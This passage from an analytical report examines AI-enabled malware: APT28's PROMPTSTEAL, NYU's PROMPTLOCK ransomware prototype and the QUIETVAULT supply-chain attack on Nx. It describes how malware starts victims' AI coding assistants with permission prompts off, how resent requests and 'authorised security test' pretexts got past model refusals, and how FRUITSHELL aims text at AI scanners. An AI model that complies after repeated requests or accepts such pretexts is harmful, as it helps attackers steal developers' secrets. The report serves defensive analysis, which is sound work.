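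The remaining drawback is that the model can write faulty commands, and the line that CERT-UA recorded appears to be an example. Two of its hardware queries request a property that Windows doesn't store under that name for that type of device. Each command in the line runs only if the one before it succeeded, so the first faulty query would probably have ended the collection after a general summary of the computer, before the malware reached the running programs or the directory of users. It would not have affected the separate request for documents. If the line had been built into PROMPTSTEAL, its author could have found the mistake with a single test and corrected it for every victim. But the model writes a new line for each victim, so correcting one would not prevent errors in the next.

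Özarslan's criticism of the design therefore holds up well, but it doesn't explain why an experienced group would use it. Simonovich argues that APT28 was testing the technique. He gives five reasons: the code is simple, it makes little effort to hide its use of AI, its operational security is poor, it exists in several versions with different ways of sending data, and Russia has often tried out cyber weapons in Ukraine. The last reason would apply to almost anything the group did there. The different versions are better evidence, because an attacker satisfied with one disguise and one way of sending data would have less reason to build others.

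The attackers emailed government officials PROMPTSTEAL, a program built to take their documents. Simonovich calls the campaign a proof of concept, but that term is misleading if it implies that the attackers meant no harm. They could have been testing the technique and trying to spy at the same time.

### What Google meant by "first"

GTIG said PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware it had seen query a model in a live operation, though there may have been earlier cases that Google did not see. PROMPTFLUX also queries a model while running, but it does not qualify because it had not been used in a real attack.

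The narrow wording matters because PROMPTSTEAL was probably not the first malware to query a model. *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (Paganini, 2025) describes a program, found by SentinelOne's researchers, that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or a reverse shell. MalTerminal relies on an interface that OpenAI has since retired, which suggests that it dates from well before 2025. The researchers found no evidence of its use in the real world, and it may have been a demonstration or a tool for authorised security tests. MalTerminal is consistent with GTIG's claim, but it casts doubt on MITRE ATT&CK's description of LAMEHUG as the first known malware to build AI into its attack workflow.

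GTIG also reported that the malware was still under development, with "new samples adding obfuscation and changing the C2 method". C2, or command and control, is how the program communicates with the attackers' server. GTIG did not date these samples or describe them further, and they may be no later than the ones CERT-UA found in July. GTIG's account of how PROMPTSTEAL works describes only the image generator. The emailed version differs from it only in encoding its requests and in sending data by web upload instead of file transfer, which matches the two changes GTIG reported. If GTIG first saw the image generator in June and the emailed program in July, the "new samples" could be the emailed program. They could equally be others that nobody has described in public. GTIG mentions no change in what the malware asks the model to do.

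### Victims and later use

CERT-UA, GTIG and the companies that examined the samples give no number of recipients, infected computers or stolen documents. CERT-UA established that the attackers sent the emails, but did not report whether any official opened the attachment or whether any data reached the attackers. Splunk's interception shows that the model supplied usable-looking commands when an analyst ran the program, but it does not show what PROMPTSTEAL did to any victim. If Hugging Face and the company hosting the model kept records, the fixed wording of the two requests would make it fairly easy for them to count the machines that had sent them.

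Reports from 2026 add little evidence that APT28 kept using PROMPTSTEAL. The Record's *Ukraine says Russia is deploying AI-powered malware on the battlefield* covers a report by Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, which found that Russia had greatly expanded its use of AI in cyber operations over the previous year. Although the headline is in the present tense, the article's example of malware that generates commands as it runs is LAMEHUG, from 2025. For the other named example, a backdoor called ScopeCreep, Russian operators used AI only during development, to refine the malware.

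Whatever commands the model returns, PROMPTSTEAL contacts Hugging Face, runs a burst of inventory commands, copies documents into one folder and uploads them. Officials repeated to The Record the usual claim that malware which gets its commands from a model is harder to detect because it doesn't rely on predictable patterns of behaviour, but this is mostly wrong for PROMPTSTEAL.

APT28's better-documented tools do more than PROMPTSTEAL and don't use a model. According to ESET, the group has used BEARDSHELL and a heavily modified version of Covenant, an open-source hacking tool, since April 2024 for long-term surveillance of Ukrainian military personnel. A third program, SLIMAGENT, records keystrokes, takes screenshots and copies the clipboard. CERT-UA first described it in June 2025, a month before LAMEHUG, and ESET traced its code to a tool that APT28 had used in the 2010s. When it sent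 out PROMPTSTEAL, the group was evidently already capable of maintaining sophisticated malware for years, which supports Simonovich's view that PROMPTSTEAL was a side experiment.

The group has since started using other new tools. *Russia-linked APT28 uses PRISMEX to infiltrate Ukraine and allied infrastructure* (Paganini, 2026) describes a campaign active since September 2025 with malware that hides data inside other files. *APT28-Linked HOOKEDGE Backdoor Targets European Government and Diplomatic Organizations* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports another backdoor, which the security company Recorded Future linked to APT28 with moderate confidence. APT28 may still be using PROMPTSTEAL, since a small operation could easily go unnoticed, but if the experiment had given the group a clear advantage, some sign of wider use would probably have appeared by now. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence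 Group wrote that it had not yet seen any government-backed group achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI.

By September 2026 another Russia-linked group was relying on a model much more heavily. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) covers an Anthropic report that the group had used the company's Claude model in a large espionage campaign against Ukrainian government agencies and makers of military drones. Anthropic's identification of the group matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, not APT28. The attackers used the model to run their operation, so they did not need to put it inside a program on the victim's computer. An attacker working this way can show the model a command's output and have it correct mistakes, which PROMPTSTEAL could not do.

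## PROMPTLOCK, university ransomware mistaken for a criminal's

Unlike PROMPTSTEAL, PROMPTLOCK can correct a model's mistakes. It runs each script the model writes, sends back the result, and requests a new version if the script failed. It also uses a model at every stage of the attack, from searching the machine to writing the ransom note, which makes it the most ambitious of the five programs on Google's list. But there is no evidence that anyone has attacked a victim with it. Researchers at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering wrote it and call it Ransomware 3.0.

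### From discovery to correction

ESET found the program on VirusTotal on 25 August 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks*. Anton Cherepanov, one of the two ESET researchers who analysed it, knew only that someone in the United States had uploaded it. ESET announced the discovery on 26 August, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*. In its post, ESET (2025) called the program the first known AI-powered ransomware, but said it had not seen it used in an actual attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. The post lists seven files, four for Linux and three for Windows.

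In a press release on 27 August, ESET (2025) again called PROMPTLOCK a proof of concept, but also described it as a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate. The university announced its research on 28 August, according to NYU's *Cybersecurity News and Insights*. That date fits the account in NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, in which ESET learned of the program's academic origin two days after its own announcement. On 3 September, ESET added a correction to its post, writing that academic researchers had contacted it and that their prototype "closely resembles" the samples. Md Raz, a doctoral student and the study's lead author, confirmed in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that his team had uploaded the program during final testing.

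ESET's mistake was smaller than the university's account suggests. ESET's statements from August show that it had correctly guessed the program was a proof of concept. It didn't know that a university team had written it, though, and its press release treated the find as news about cybercrime. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, which is based on what the researchers told the outlet, reported instead that ESET had judged the files to be functional ransomware made by malicious actors. Some of the alarm came from reporters. CyberScoop's first article opened by saying that ESET claimed to have found AI-powered ransomware "in the wild", which normally means in use against real targets, but further down it quoted ESET saying nearly the opposite.

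Raz told iTnews that the episode showed such systems were "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts", but it is weak evidence for that. People were misled mainly because the team had uploaded the files without clearly marking where they came from. The program also contained a hint that nobody meant to make money with it. The Bitcoin address for the ransom reportedly belongs to Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, so a victim's payment would not have reached the attacker.

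ESET stood by its claim to have found the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That claim depends on counting a laboratory prototype as a case. Another candidate is MalTerminal, a program that could use GPT-4 to write ransomware. SentinelOne described it a few weeks later, but it is probably older.

### A program made mostly of requests

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program written in Go that contains very little ready-made attack code. It carries written requests for a model, the attacker's public encryption key, and an interpreter for Lua, a small scripting language that many legitimate programs also include. The interpreter runs any Lua code the model sends, and the same script can run on Windows, Linux or a small industrial computer. The team first tried including a full Go compiler, but that made the program about 90 MB for each operating system,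 compared with about 10 MB with Lua.

The attack has four phases. In reconnaissance, the model writes one script that reports basic facts about the machine, such as its operating system and user name, and another that lists every file in the user's home folder. In the second phase, which the researchers call leverage, the model picks out files from this list that look sensitive based on their names, types and locations, then writes a script to open them and summarises their contents. In the launch phase, it chooses whether to encrypt, steal or destroy the chosen files and writes a script to do so. Finally, it writes a ransom note based on what it has learned about the victim.

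After most scripts run, the program sends the output to the model and prompts it to judge whether the script worked. If the script failed, the program includes the model's comments in the next request for code. The program also has a built-in routine for uploading files in case the model's upload script fails.

Each request covers a single task, so the model never receives the whole plan. Most of the requests resemble ordinary administration, such as checking files for personal information or backing them up. But one asks which kind of attack the machine is most vulnerable to, and the request for the ransom note mentions a compromised victim and an attacker.

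The scripts differ between runs because the researchers left the models' usual randomness switched on, each victim's machine supplies different details for the requests, and a failed attempt changes the model's next input. Raz and colleagues found no two identical pieces of generated code in all their experiments. They print three encryption scripts that one model generated for the same task in the same environment, and each organises the work and converts bytes differently.

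All three scripts nevertheless implement the same cipher, because the request specifies it and includes an outline of the code. PROMPTLOCK adapts to its victim in a way that PROMPTSTEAL does not, since the model can base its choices on the victim's files. But it has to choose from a list of three attacks that its developers fixed in advance.

Raz and colleagues argue that the variation defeats traditional defences, but this is doubtful for scanners that check files. The Lua scripts run in memory and need not be saved to disk, so such a scanner would miss them even if they were identical every time. It can check only the Go program, which doesn't change between runs. Raz told CyberScoop that none of the major antivirus products had detected the upload, which is not surprising for a new program not known to be related to other malware. ESET then gave it a detection name and published digital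 fingerprints for the seven files.

### What the experiments found

The researchers tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b. In the experiments, the smaller model ran on a separate machine with two powerful graphics cards, although ESET's statement that PROMPTLOCK used it "locally" could suggest that it ran on the victim's computer. The model takes up about 14 GB, and one of the victim machines in the tests had only 4 GB of memory. Cherepanov told CyberScoop that attackers could likewise connect an infected network to a model on a server elsewhere, and if they ran that server themselves, no outside company could cut off their access by cancelling a key.

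The researchers used three kinds of target machine: a Windows 10 personal computer, a company server running Linux, and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that stood in for an industrial controller. Each held between 200 and 500 files, including ten sensitive ones that the researchers had planted. They report 30 runs, ten on each kind of machine, and their percentages imply that each model was tested in all 30. The table shows how often each step succeeded, in per cent.

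| Step | Larger model: PC | Larger: server | Larger: controller | Smaller model: PC | Smaller: server | Smaller: controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the machine | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| List the files | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pick out sensitive files | 100 | 90 | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Read those files | 20 | 10 | 40 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Choose an attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
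| Carry out the attack | 70 (steal) | 90 (encrypt) | 100 (destroy) | 50 (steal) | 80 (encrypt) | 90 (destroy) |
| Write the ransom note | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The perfect scores for choosing an attack don't show much independent judgement, because the request came with guidelines. The row for picking out sensitive files is hard to interpret. Raz and colleagues write that success required the model to identify all ten planted files, but they also report that the larger model found only 48 per cent of them on the controller, where the table gives it a score of 100. The row probably records whether the model produced a usable list.

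The last column below is a better guide to the damage. It multiplies the share of planted files that the models found by the share of listed files that the attack then reached. The result is a rough estimate because it assumes that the attack reached sensitive files as often as other files on the list.

| Model and victim | Sensitive files found | Listed files attacked successfully | Sensitive files hit, estimated |
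|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, PC | 83% | 91% | 76% |
| Larger, server | 78% | 98% | 76% |
| Larger, controller | 48% | 100% | 48% |
| Smaller, PC | 78% | 86% | 67% |
| Smaller, server | 72% | 90% | 65% |
| Smaller, controller | 38% | 93% | 35% |

The models did worst on the controller, where the important files were often settings the machine needed to work rather than private information. Averaged over the three machines, the models found 63 and 69 per cent of the sensitive files, and the attacks reached 90 and 96 per cent of the files on the models' lists. iTnews reported that the models correctly flagged 63 to 96 per cent of sensitive files, which seems to mix up these two measures.

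The low scores for reading files come from refusals. The larger model refused between 68 and 86 per cent of the requests to open and print sensitive files, depending on the machine, while the smaller one never refused anything. These refusals did not stop the attack, because the program already had a list of files to encrypt, but they made the ransom note less personal. The larger model also sometimes refused to write the ransom note or the script for destroying files, but it always complied eventually after the program automatically resent the request.

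The larger model's encryption scripts were always correct. The smaller model's scripts ran successfully on the server eight times, but only one followed the cipher's specification. Most of the errors were simple, such as putting bytes in the wrong order, and an attacker could write a matching decryption tool. In rare cases the encryption might be weak or the files unrecoverable. Repairing a different mistake for each paying victim would be a nuisance for a criminal, and victims have little reason to pay a gang that can't restore their files.

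A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure a model's input and output. Raz and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices. They ran the attack on open models instead, partly because commercial providers block such requests and can suspend the account. They write that open models could reduce the cost to zero, but that figure excludes hardware. Raz told CyberScoop that his team had rented its machines and used "a couple of GPUs".

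These sums are small beside the average ransom payment of more than $2 million that the researchers cite for 2025. Their main economic argument is that a gang could do without skilled staff and so make money from smaller victims. But their prototype starts on a machine that someone has already broken into. It cannot gain higher privileges, spread through a network, survive a restart or use advanced methods to avoid security software, and it does not negotiate with the victim. Raz and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that others could build some of the missing parts. Without those parts, a gang would still need people for much of the work. PROMPTLOCK most fully automates file encryption, which gangs had automated long before with programs they lease to one another.

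The researchers also report that PROMPTLOCK leaves few traces. In one closely monitored run on the server, the larger model found and encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files, with low disk activity and less than 30 KB of network traffic per second. They attribute this to the model's strategy of attacking only valuable files. But any program that encrypted nine files would cause little disk activity, with or without a model. An attack this narrow would also leave most of a company's systems working, which removes much of the pressure to pay unless the chosen files are irreplaceable or embarrassing. The researchers measured activity on the machine but did not test whether a security product would have caught the program.

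ESET and the researchers describe the file-destruction function differently. ESET thought it was unfinished, and Tom's Hardware commented that leaving it out made sense for a controlled experiment. In the published tests, however, it worked in 95 per cent of runs on the controller. The samples on VirusTotal may have been an earlier version. ESET may also have expected to find destructive code in the program, which needed only a prompt telling the model to write it.

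### What an upload can show

A file on VirusTotal shows only that a program exists and that someone had a copy. The uploader could be a criminal testing whether scanners recognise it, a victim who found it on a computer, or a researcher. Analysts could not tell which from PROMPTLOCK's code, because the program encrypted and stole files in the laboratory, and its behaviour would have been much the same if a criminal had written it.

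Stronger evidence comes from outside the file. ESET checked the data it receives from computers that run its software and found no sign that anyone had used PROMPTLOCK. This could not rule out an attack on computers without ESET's software, but it was a good reason for caution. With PROMPTSTEAL, by contrast, Ukraine's computer emergency response team had the emails that delivered the program to officials. PROMPTFLUX is more like PROMPTLOCK, since Google found it on VirusTotal and has reported no victims.

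One of the five families in Google's report is therefore not a threat actor's malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group had reason to know this, because ESET had published its correction two months earlier. The group's table identifies PROMPTLOCK as a proof of concept but doesn't mention the university. The table also appears in a section entitled "Threat Actors Developing Novel AI Capabilities", so a reader could wrongly attribute all five families to threat actors.

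NYU Tandon then cited Google's report in support of its own warning, writing that the findings confirmed that attackers were now creating similar malware. PROMPTSTEAL partly supports that claim, but PROMPTLOCK's inclusion in the list does not, because it is the university's own program.

The researchers said that they had released no usable ransomware, although at least seven files were on VirusTotal, which shares uploads with antivirus developers. iTnews reported that the prototype doesn't work outside the laboratory, presumably because it can't reach the team's model from elsewhere, so the researchers may still be right. Raz said that the team had withheld many scripts and other materials in case attackers could use them. He called the upload "a stroke of luck" because it had started people talking about defences.

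### Setting a trap for PROMPTLOCK

Some of the same researchers later used a similar program to test a defence. In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) planted decoy documents with hidden marks in their text among 288 files. They put a filter in front of the model to look for the marks. If the malware sent a marked document, the filter would block that request and everything after it.

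Without the filter, the attack took 177 seconds and 17 requests to the model. The two runs with the filter ended after 66 and 116 seconds, before the program had encrypted anything. The model's work was also uneven across the three runs, as the first step, describing the machine, took one attempt in two of them and five in the other.

Three runs are a small test, and the filter would protect victims only if whoever operates the attacker's model agreed to install it, which a criminal with a private server would not do. The trap works when the program sends a document's contents to the model, and the 2026 test used the smaller model, which had helped with that. With the larger model, the trap might never have gone off, because in the 2025 experiments that model usually refused to write the script that opened the files, yet the attack still went on to encrypt them.

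### Ransomware gangs and models in 2026

Published reports describe several extortion attacks in which criminals used AI models, but none confirms that criminals have used ransomware that, like PROMPTLOCK, carries its own prompts for a model and runs the replies on the victim's machine.

SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* (2025) cited an August 2025 Anthropic report as early evidence that criminals were already using AI for extortion, although PROMPTLOCK itself was only a prototype. Criminals had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into networks, choose what to steal and write ransom notes, with demands that sometimes exceeded $500,000. CyberScoop reported that they targeted at least 17 organisations. The passages that the two outlets quote describe theft and threats, not encrypted files. The criminals also used Claude Code to carry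 out the attacks, instead of building a program that sent requests to the model.

The closest case to PROMPTLOCK is JADEPUFFER, which the security company Sysdig reported in July 2026. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) called it agentic ransomware, meaning that a model carried out the attack step by step. A person had set up the infrastructure, supplied credentials and chosen the victim, according to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*. The model then reached a database server. SC Media's *1st ‘agentic ransomware’ JADEPUFFER invades database at machine speed* reports that it encrypted 1,342 configuration entries with the database's own encryption function. Sysdig inferred the model's role from long explanatory comments in the code and from the speed of the corrections, one of which took 31 seconds.

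JADEPUFFER's ransom scheme did not work. The attack created an encryption key but never saved it or sent it to the attacker, so nobody could have restored the data even if the victim had paid. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note matches an example from programming documentation, which the model may have reproduced from its training data. JADEPUFFER was a real attack with an unusable payment address, which had looked like a sign that PROMPTLOCK was only a test.

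Two established ransomware operations divided the work between people and AI differently. Sophos recovered files from an AI programming tool used by the gang behind the Aur0ra ransomware, along with some of the gang's instructions in Russian. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) reports that the agents mapped victims' networks, searched for passwords and moved between machines. People broke in beforehand and deployed the ransomware afterwards.

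The other case is an attack on British schools in September 2026 by a criminal using the 3AM ransomware. Baciu, writing for the security company Bitdefender in *3AM Hits European Schools*, concluded that a person had probably chosen the tasks while a model handled the retries. After a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether it changed a single item or was a complete rewrite. Baciu could not examine the attacker's machine and did not claim to know which model was used or whether someone was copying its answers by hand. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (2026) reports that the attack encrypted 37 machines and that researchers first saw 3AM's encrypting program in February 2023.

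Gangs have good reason to keep the encrypting program they have. It already works, they can decrypt what it encrypts, and a model that rewrote it for each victim could introduce errors like those of gpt-oss-20b. Models are more useful for the work that changes from one network to the next. Bob McArdle, who directs cybercrime research at the security company TrendAI, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (2026) that gangs had so far used AI mainly for speed and efficiency, including to find the most important data inside an organisation. PROMPTLOCK's models did the same job when they picked files from a list. McArdle expects gangs to become much more inventive in 2027.

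## QUIETVAULT, a credential thief that uses the victim's own AI tools

On 26 August 2025, the day ESET announced PROMPTLOCK, attackers began distributing the malware that Google calls QUIETVAULT. It published secrets belonging to more than 1,700 people, which makes it the best-documented case of real harm among the five families. But ordinary code collected most of those secrets, and the AI part added little.

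The victims were software developers. JavaScript programmers usually install packages of ready-made code from a public registry called npm. Many keep their own code on GitHub, which stores projects in repositories and also runs npm. Both services issue tokens, which let a program act for an account holder without a password. A thief may be able to use a stolen GitHub token to read a company's private code, or a stolen npm token to publish a new version of a well-known package under its real name.

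In 2025, npm automatically ran any script that a package's author had set to run after installation. Many packages use such scripts for legitimate setup, but a malicious script can start before the developer has used the package.

Many developers also have an AI assistant that they operate by typing commands. QUIETVAULT looked for three, which Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q. These assistants send requests to a model online and can search files and run commands on the developer's computer. They normally ask permission before doing anything risky, but they have settings that skip this step.

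### The link to Nx

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) states that an unknown group injected QUIETVAULT into the package for Nx, a popular tool for building large JavaScript projects. The report draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. The earlier November table from Google Threat Intelligence Group didn't include how QUIETVAULT reached its victims, but its description matched the malware in Nx. The attack is usually called "s1ngularity", after the name of the repositories the malware created.

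The attackers got in through a mistake in Nx's automated checks. According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), the team added a check on 21 August that could run commands hidden in the title of a proposed code change. Someone pointed out the flaw on X about six hours later, and the team removed the check the next day. But it remained in old branches of the project, and on 24 August an attacker used one of them to steal the token Nx needed to publish its packages. Google Cloud dates the injection of QUIETVAULT to that day, but the first infected package appeared two days later.

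Nx was an attractive target because it is widely used. Estimates of its weekly downloads range from 4 million to about 6 million, the figure Strumpflohner gives in *S1ngularity* on behalf of the Nx team. The attackers published eight infected versions of the main package, starting at 6:32 pm US Eastern time on 26 August, and npm removed them at 10:44 pm, a little over four hours later. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, gives 5 hours and 20 minutes, apparently counting until an Nx owner revoked the attackers' access. Two less important packages stayed available for nearly 12 hours.

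Some victims had no Nx project. Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code, installed the latest version of Nx whenever it started, to check the version number. During those four hours, opening VS Code with the extension installed was enough to run the malware.

Recent genuine versions of Nx came with a signed record of where they had been built. The infected versions lacked this record, which helped the maintainers work out what had happened, but npm didn't require it and installed the infected packages anyway.

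### The theft

QUIETVAULT stopped immediately on Windows. On macOS and Linux, it collected the GitHub and npm tokens and the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and keys for other services. GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) found that 85 per cent of the infected systems ran macOS.

The malware then checked for the three AI assistants. If it found one, it started the assistant with permission requests turned off and prompted it to list files that might contain secrets. The assistant was supposed to record only the files' locations, and QUIETVAULT's own code copied the files.

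QUIETVAULT used the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded the stolen data there in an encoding that anyone could reverse. It also added a line to the victim's terminal settings that tried to shut down the computer whenever a new terminal window opened. This was odd behavior for credential-stealing malware because it gave developers a reason to look for the cause.

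Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that the attackers chose GitHub so they would not need their own server, which investigators might have traced. Using GitHub also let any other criminal take the secrets and left evidence that security companies could count. The count is incomplete because the malware may have run without uploading anything on the computers of people who didn't have GitHub's command-line tool.

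### Three waves of damage

On 28 August, attackers began a second, larger leak by using the stolen GitHub tokens to rename private repositories and make them public. A third wave, from 31 August, affected a single organisation. The table gives the counts from two security companies.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| First wave: extent | More than 1,700 users | 1,346 repositories, of which 1,079 contained a secret |
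| First wave: secrets | More than 2,000 | 2,349, about half still valid when tested |
| Second wave: private repositories made public | More than 6,700, from at least 480 accounts | 10,767 |
| Second wave: secrets in them | Thousands of valid ones | 82,901, of which 11,168 were valid |
| Third wave: repositories made public | More than 500 | Not counted |

The two companies' counts roughly agree for the first wave but not for the second. Part of the gap may come from GitHub removing repositories while the companies were counting them. Even by the lower figure, the second wave was serious. Two-thirds of the 480 accounts belonged to organisations, one of which had more than 700 repositories exposed.

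Much of this was avoidable. GitHub hid the first set of repositories on the morning of 27 August, but that didn't cancel the stolen tokens in them. Wiz found that almost 90 per cent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked a day later, and almost 80 per cent on the evening of 29 August. GitHub then revoked them in bulk, which left about 5 per cent working. Many victims probably didn't know they had anything to cancel. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority said this was the first they had heard of the leak.

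### One company, from laptop to cloud

In a case described by Google Cloud, an employee of one of Mandiant's clients opened a code editor with Nx Console installed, and QUIETVAULT stole the employee's GitHub token. Two days later, a group that Google tracks as UNC6426 was searching the company's GitHub environment with NORDSTREAM, an existing tool for extracting secrets from automated build systems. The group found the credentials of a service account, an account meant for programs.

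The company's build system could log in to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, to install new software. It had far more permissions there than it needed, including permission to create new roles. UNC6426 used this to make itself an administrator less than 72 hours after the first infection. It then read stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and made all of the company's internal GitHub repositories public. The company noticed on the third day and quickly removed the intruders.

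Google Cloud withheld the dates to protect the client, but the name of the repository QUIETVAULT created matches versions of Nx published late on 26 August. UNC6426 therefore probably reached AWS around 29 August, when most of the leaked tokens had not yet been revoked.

It isn't clear whether UNC6426 also attacked Nx. Google Cloud attributes the original compromise to an unknown group. UNC6426 named the client's repositories in the style used in the second wave, so it may have carried out at least some of that wave or copied the style.

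The report's summary overstates AI's role in this intrusion. It says that attackers used language models to harvest credentials and move from a developer's machine to "full cloud administration access". In the detailed account, QUIETVAULT used an assistant on the employee's computer to try to list files, but Google Cloud mentions no later use of a model. The intrusion depended on the GitHub token, and an AWS role with excessive permissions helped the attackers much more than the assistant did.

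### How well the AI search worked

The search could run only on a machine that had one of the three assistants. Wiz found at least one on roughly half of the victims' machines, usually Claude, while GitGuardian put the share at 33 per cent. The search also failed on some machines that had an assistant, because the account had run out of credit or the login was invalid. Claude's setting for skipping permission questions sometimes needed an approval that the user had never given.

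Wiz found that Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests and that Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but its default restriction to the current project's folder blocked almost a quarter of its searches. Across all three tools, many searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

GitGuardian counted 366 systems on which QUIETVAULT had tried to use an assistant. Only 95 of them (26 per cent) produced the requested list. Wiz found files from the AI search, including the useless lists of Nx files, in 250 of the thousand or more cases it examined. About half of those victims had an assistant, so the search produced something on at most half of the machines where it could have run. The companies may have defined success differently, but by either count the search failed at least as often as it worked.

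The AI search also found few secrets. The 250 cases contained more than 20,000 files, in which Wiz found fewer than 100 different valid secrets, or less than one for every 200 files. Even if Wiz's total of more than 2,000 secrets includes these, they make up less than 5 per cent of it. Most of the secrets the AI search found were keys for cloud platforms and AI services, which criminals can use or sell. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency, although the attackers' first request was mainly a search for digital wallets.

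The attackers changed the request at least twice in about two hours. The second version presented the search as an authorised security test, but the mention of penetration testing led to more refusals. The third described an ordinary search for configuration files. Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen a pretext like the security test work for an attacker linked to China, who got help from Gemini by claiming to be in a hacking competition after it had refused a more direct request. That attacker could keep rephrasing until something worked, but each copy of QUIETVAULT carried one fixed request.

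The attackers could, however, learn from one version to the next. Each version of the request used a slightly different repository name, so they could have compared the results by looking on GitHub. According to the advisory's timeline and Wiz's list of versions, they published one package with the wallet request and another with the security-test request a minute apart. This may have been a deliberate comparison, or a rushed release in which somebody forgot to update one of the two.

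An ordinary program could easily have done this search, because the wallet request already listed the file names and folders to look for. It would have run on every infected machine, without depending on an AI tool that might refuse or lack credit. Google Cloud reports that a group it calls UNC6566 later used compromised npm packages to install TRUFFLEHOG, an existing scanner that finds passwords and keys.

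### Using the victim's account

The attackers may have hoped that an AI assistant's search would attract less attention than their own. An unknown script reading files throughout a developer's home folder is suspicious, but Claude Code or Gemini CLI might do the same during normal work. This search still looked unusual because an installation script had started the assistant, and installing a package doesn't usually involve asking a model to search the computer. Google Cloud recommends that companies monitor AI assistants as closely as they monitor administrators' command-line tools, including which program started them.

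Unlike PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, QUIETVAULT carried no API key that a provider could cancel. Each request went through the victim's own account, and the victim paid for it. To the provider, the request came from a real customer on their usual machine. Suspending the account would have cut off the victim without stopping the malware on other infected machines. The provider could still try to recognise the request, which was the same for everyone who had installed a given version.

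The drawback for the attackers is that they can't choose the model or ensure one is available. They found none on at least half of the machines.

QUIETVAULT's code changed between versions because the attackers published new packages, not because it rewrote itself. David Sancho of Trend Micro told O'Flaherty that all the samples in Google's report asked Gemini to modify their source code, but this is wrong for QUIETVAULT. By November, O'Flaherty reported, more than half of leading scanners detected it. That did little to help people who had installed it in August, since the attackers had needed only a few hours.

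### What changed afterwards

Nx stopped using npm tokens the next day. It moved to trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a package directly from a project's approved build system, so there is no long-lived token to steal. npm had made this generally available on 31 July, less than four weeks before the attack. Nx also began requiring a person to approve each release with a second login step. Nx Console no longer installs the latest version of Nx to check its version number.

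The npm registry took longer to tighten its rules. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) came out in September in response to Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread itself from one npm package to another, rather than to the Nx attack. From mid-October, new tokens that could publish packages expired after seven days by default and 90 days at most, as GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced. Before then, they could last indefinitely. The new limits wouldn't have saved Nx if its token had been new, because the attackers used it within two days of stealing it.

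Version 12 of npm's installation program, released in July 2026, addressed QUIETVAULT's method more directly. It no longer runs packages' installation scripts unless the developer has allowed them, a change that GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) had explained the month before. An attacker could still move the malware into code that runs when developers use the package. Paul McCarty, a researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026), also expects many developers to approve blocked scripts without checking them, because they want their software to build.

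Two other changes would have helped with the Nx attack. GitHub made its automatic update tool, Dependabot, wait three days before proposing a new version of a package. The infected versions of Nx were gone in four hours, so Dependabot wouldn't have proposed them, but the delay doesn't apply to people who update by hand. In March 2026, GitHub also began letting anyone who finds a leaked token of the type used by its command-line tool have it revoked. In August 2025, investigators could see that hundreds of these tokens were public and still working, but they had to wait for GitHub to act.

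The accounts from Nx, GitHub and the security companies mention no change that Anthropic, Google or Amazon made to their AI assistants because of QUIETVAULT. Anthropic improved a warning in Claude Code after Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* reported a separate weakness. A better warning would probably have made little difference here, because QUIETVAULT started the assistants with their permission prompts turned off. The models' refusals and Gemini's restriction to one folder stopped some of its searches, but both protections were in place before the attack began.

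## FRUITSHELL, a reverse shell with text aimed at AI scanners

FRUITSHELL contains text meant for an AI tool that a defender might use to inspect it, whereas QUIETVAULT's prompt was meant for an AI assistant on the victim's computer. FRUITSHELL never contacts a model and doesn't change its own code. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published only one table row about it in November 2025.

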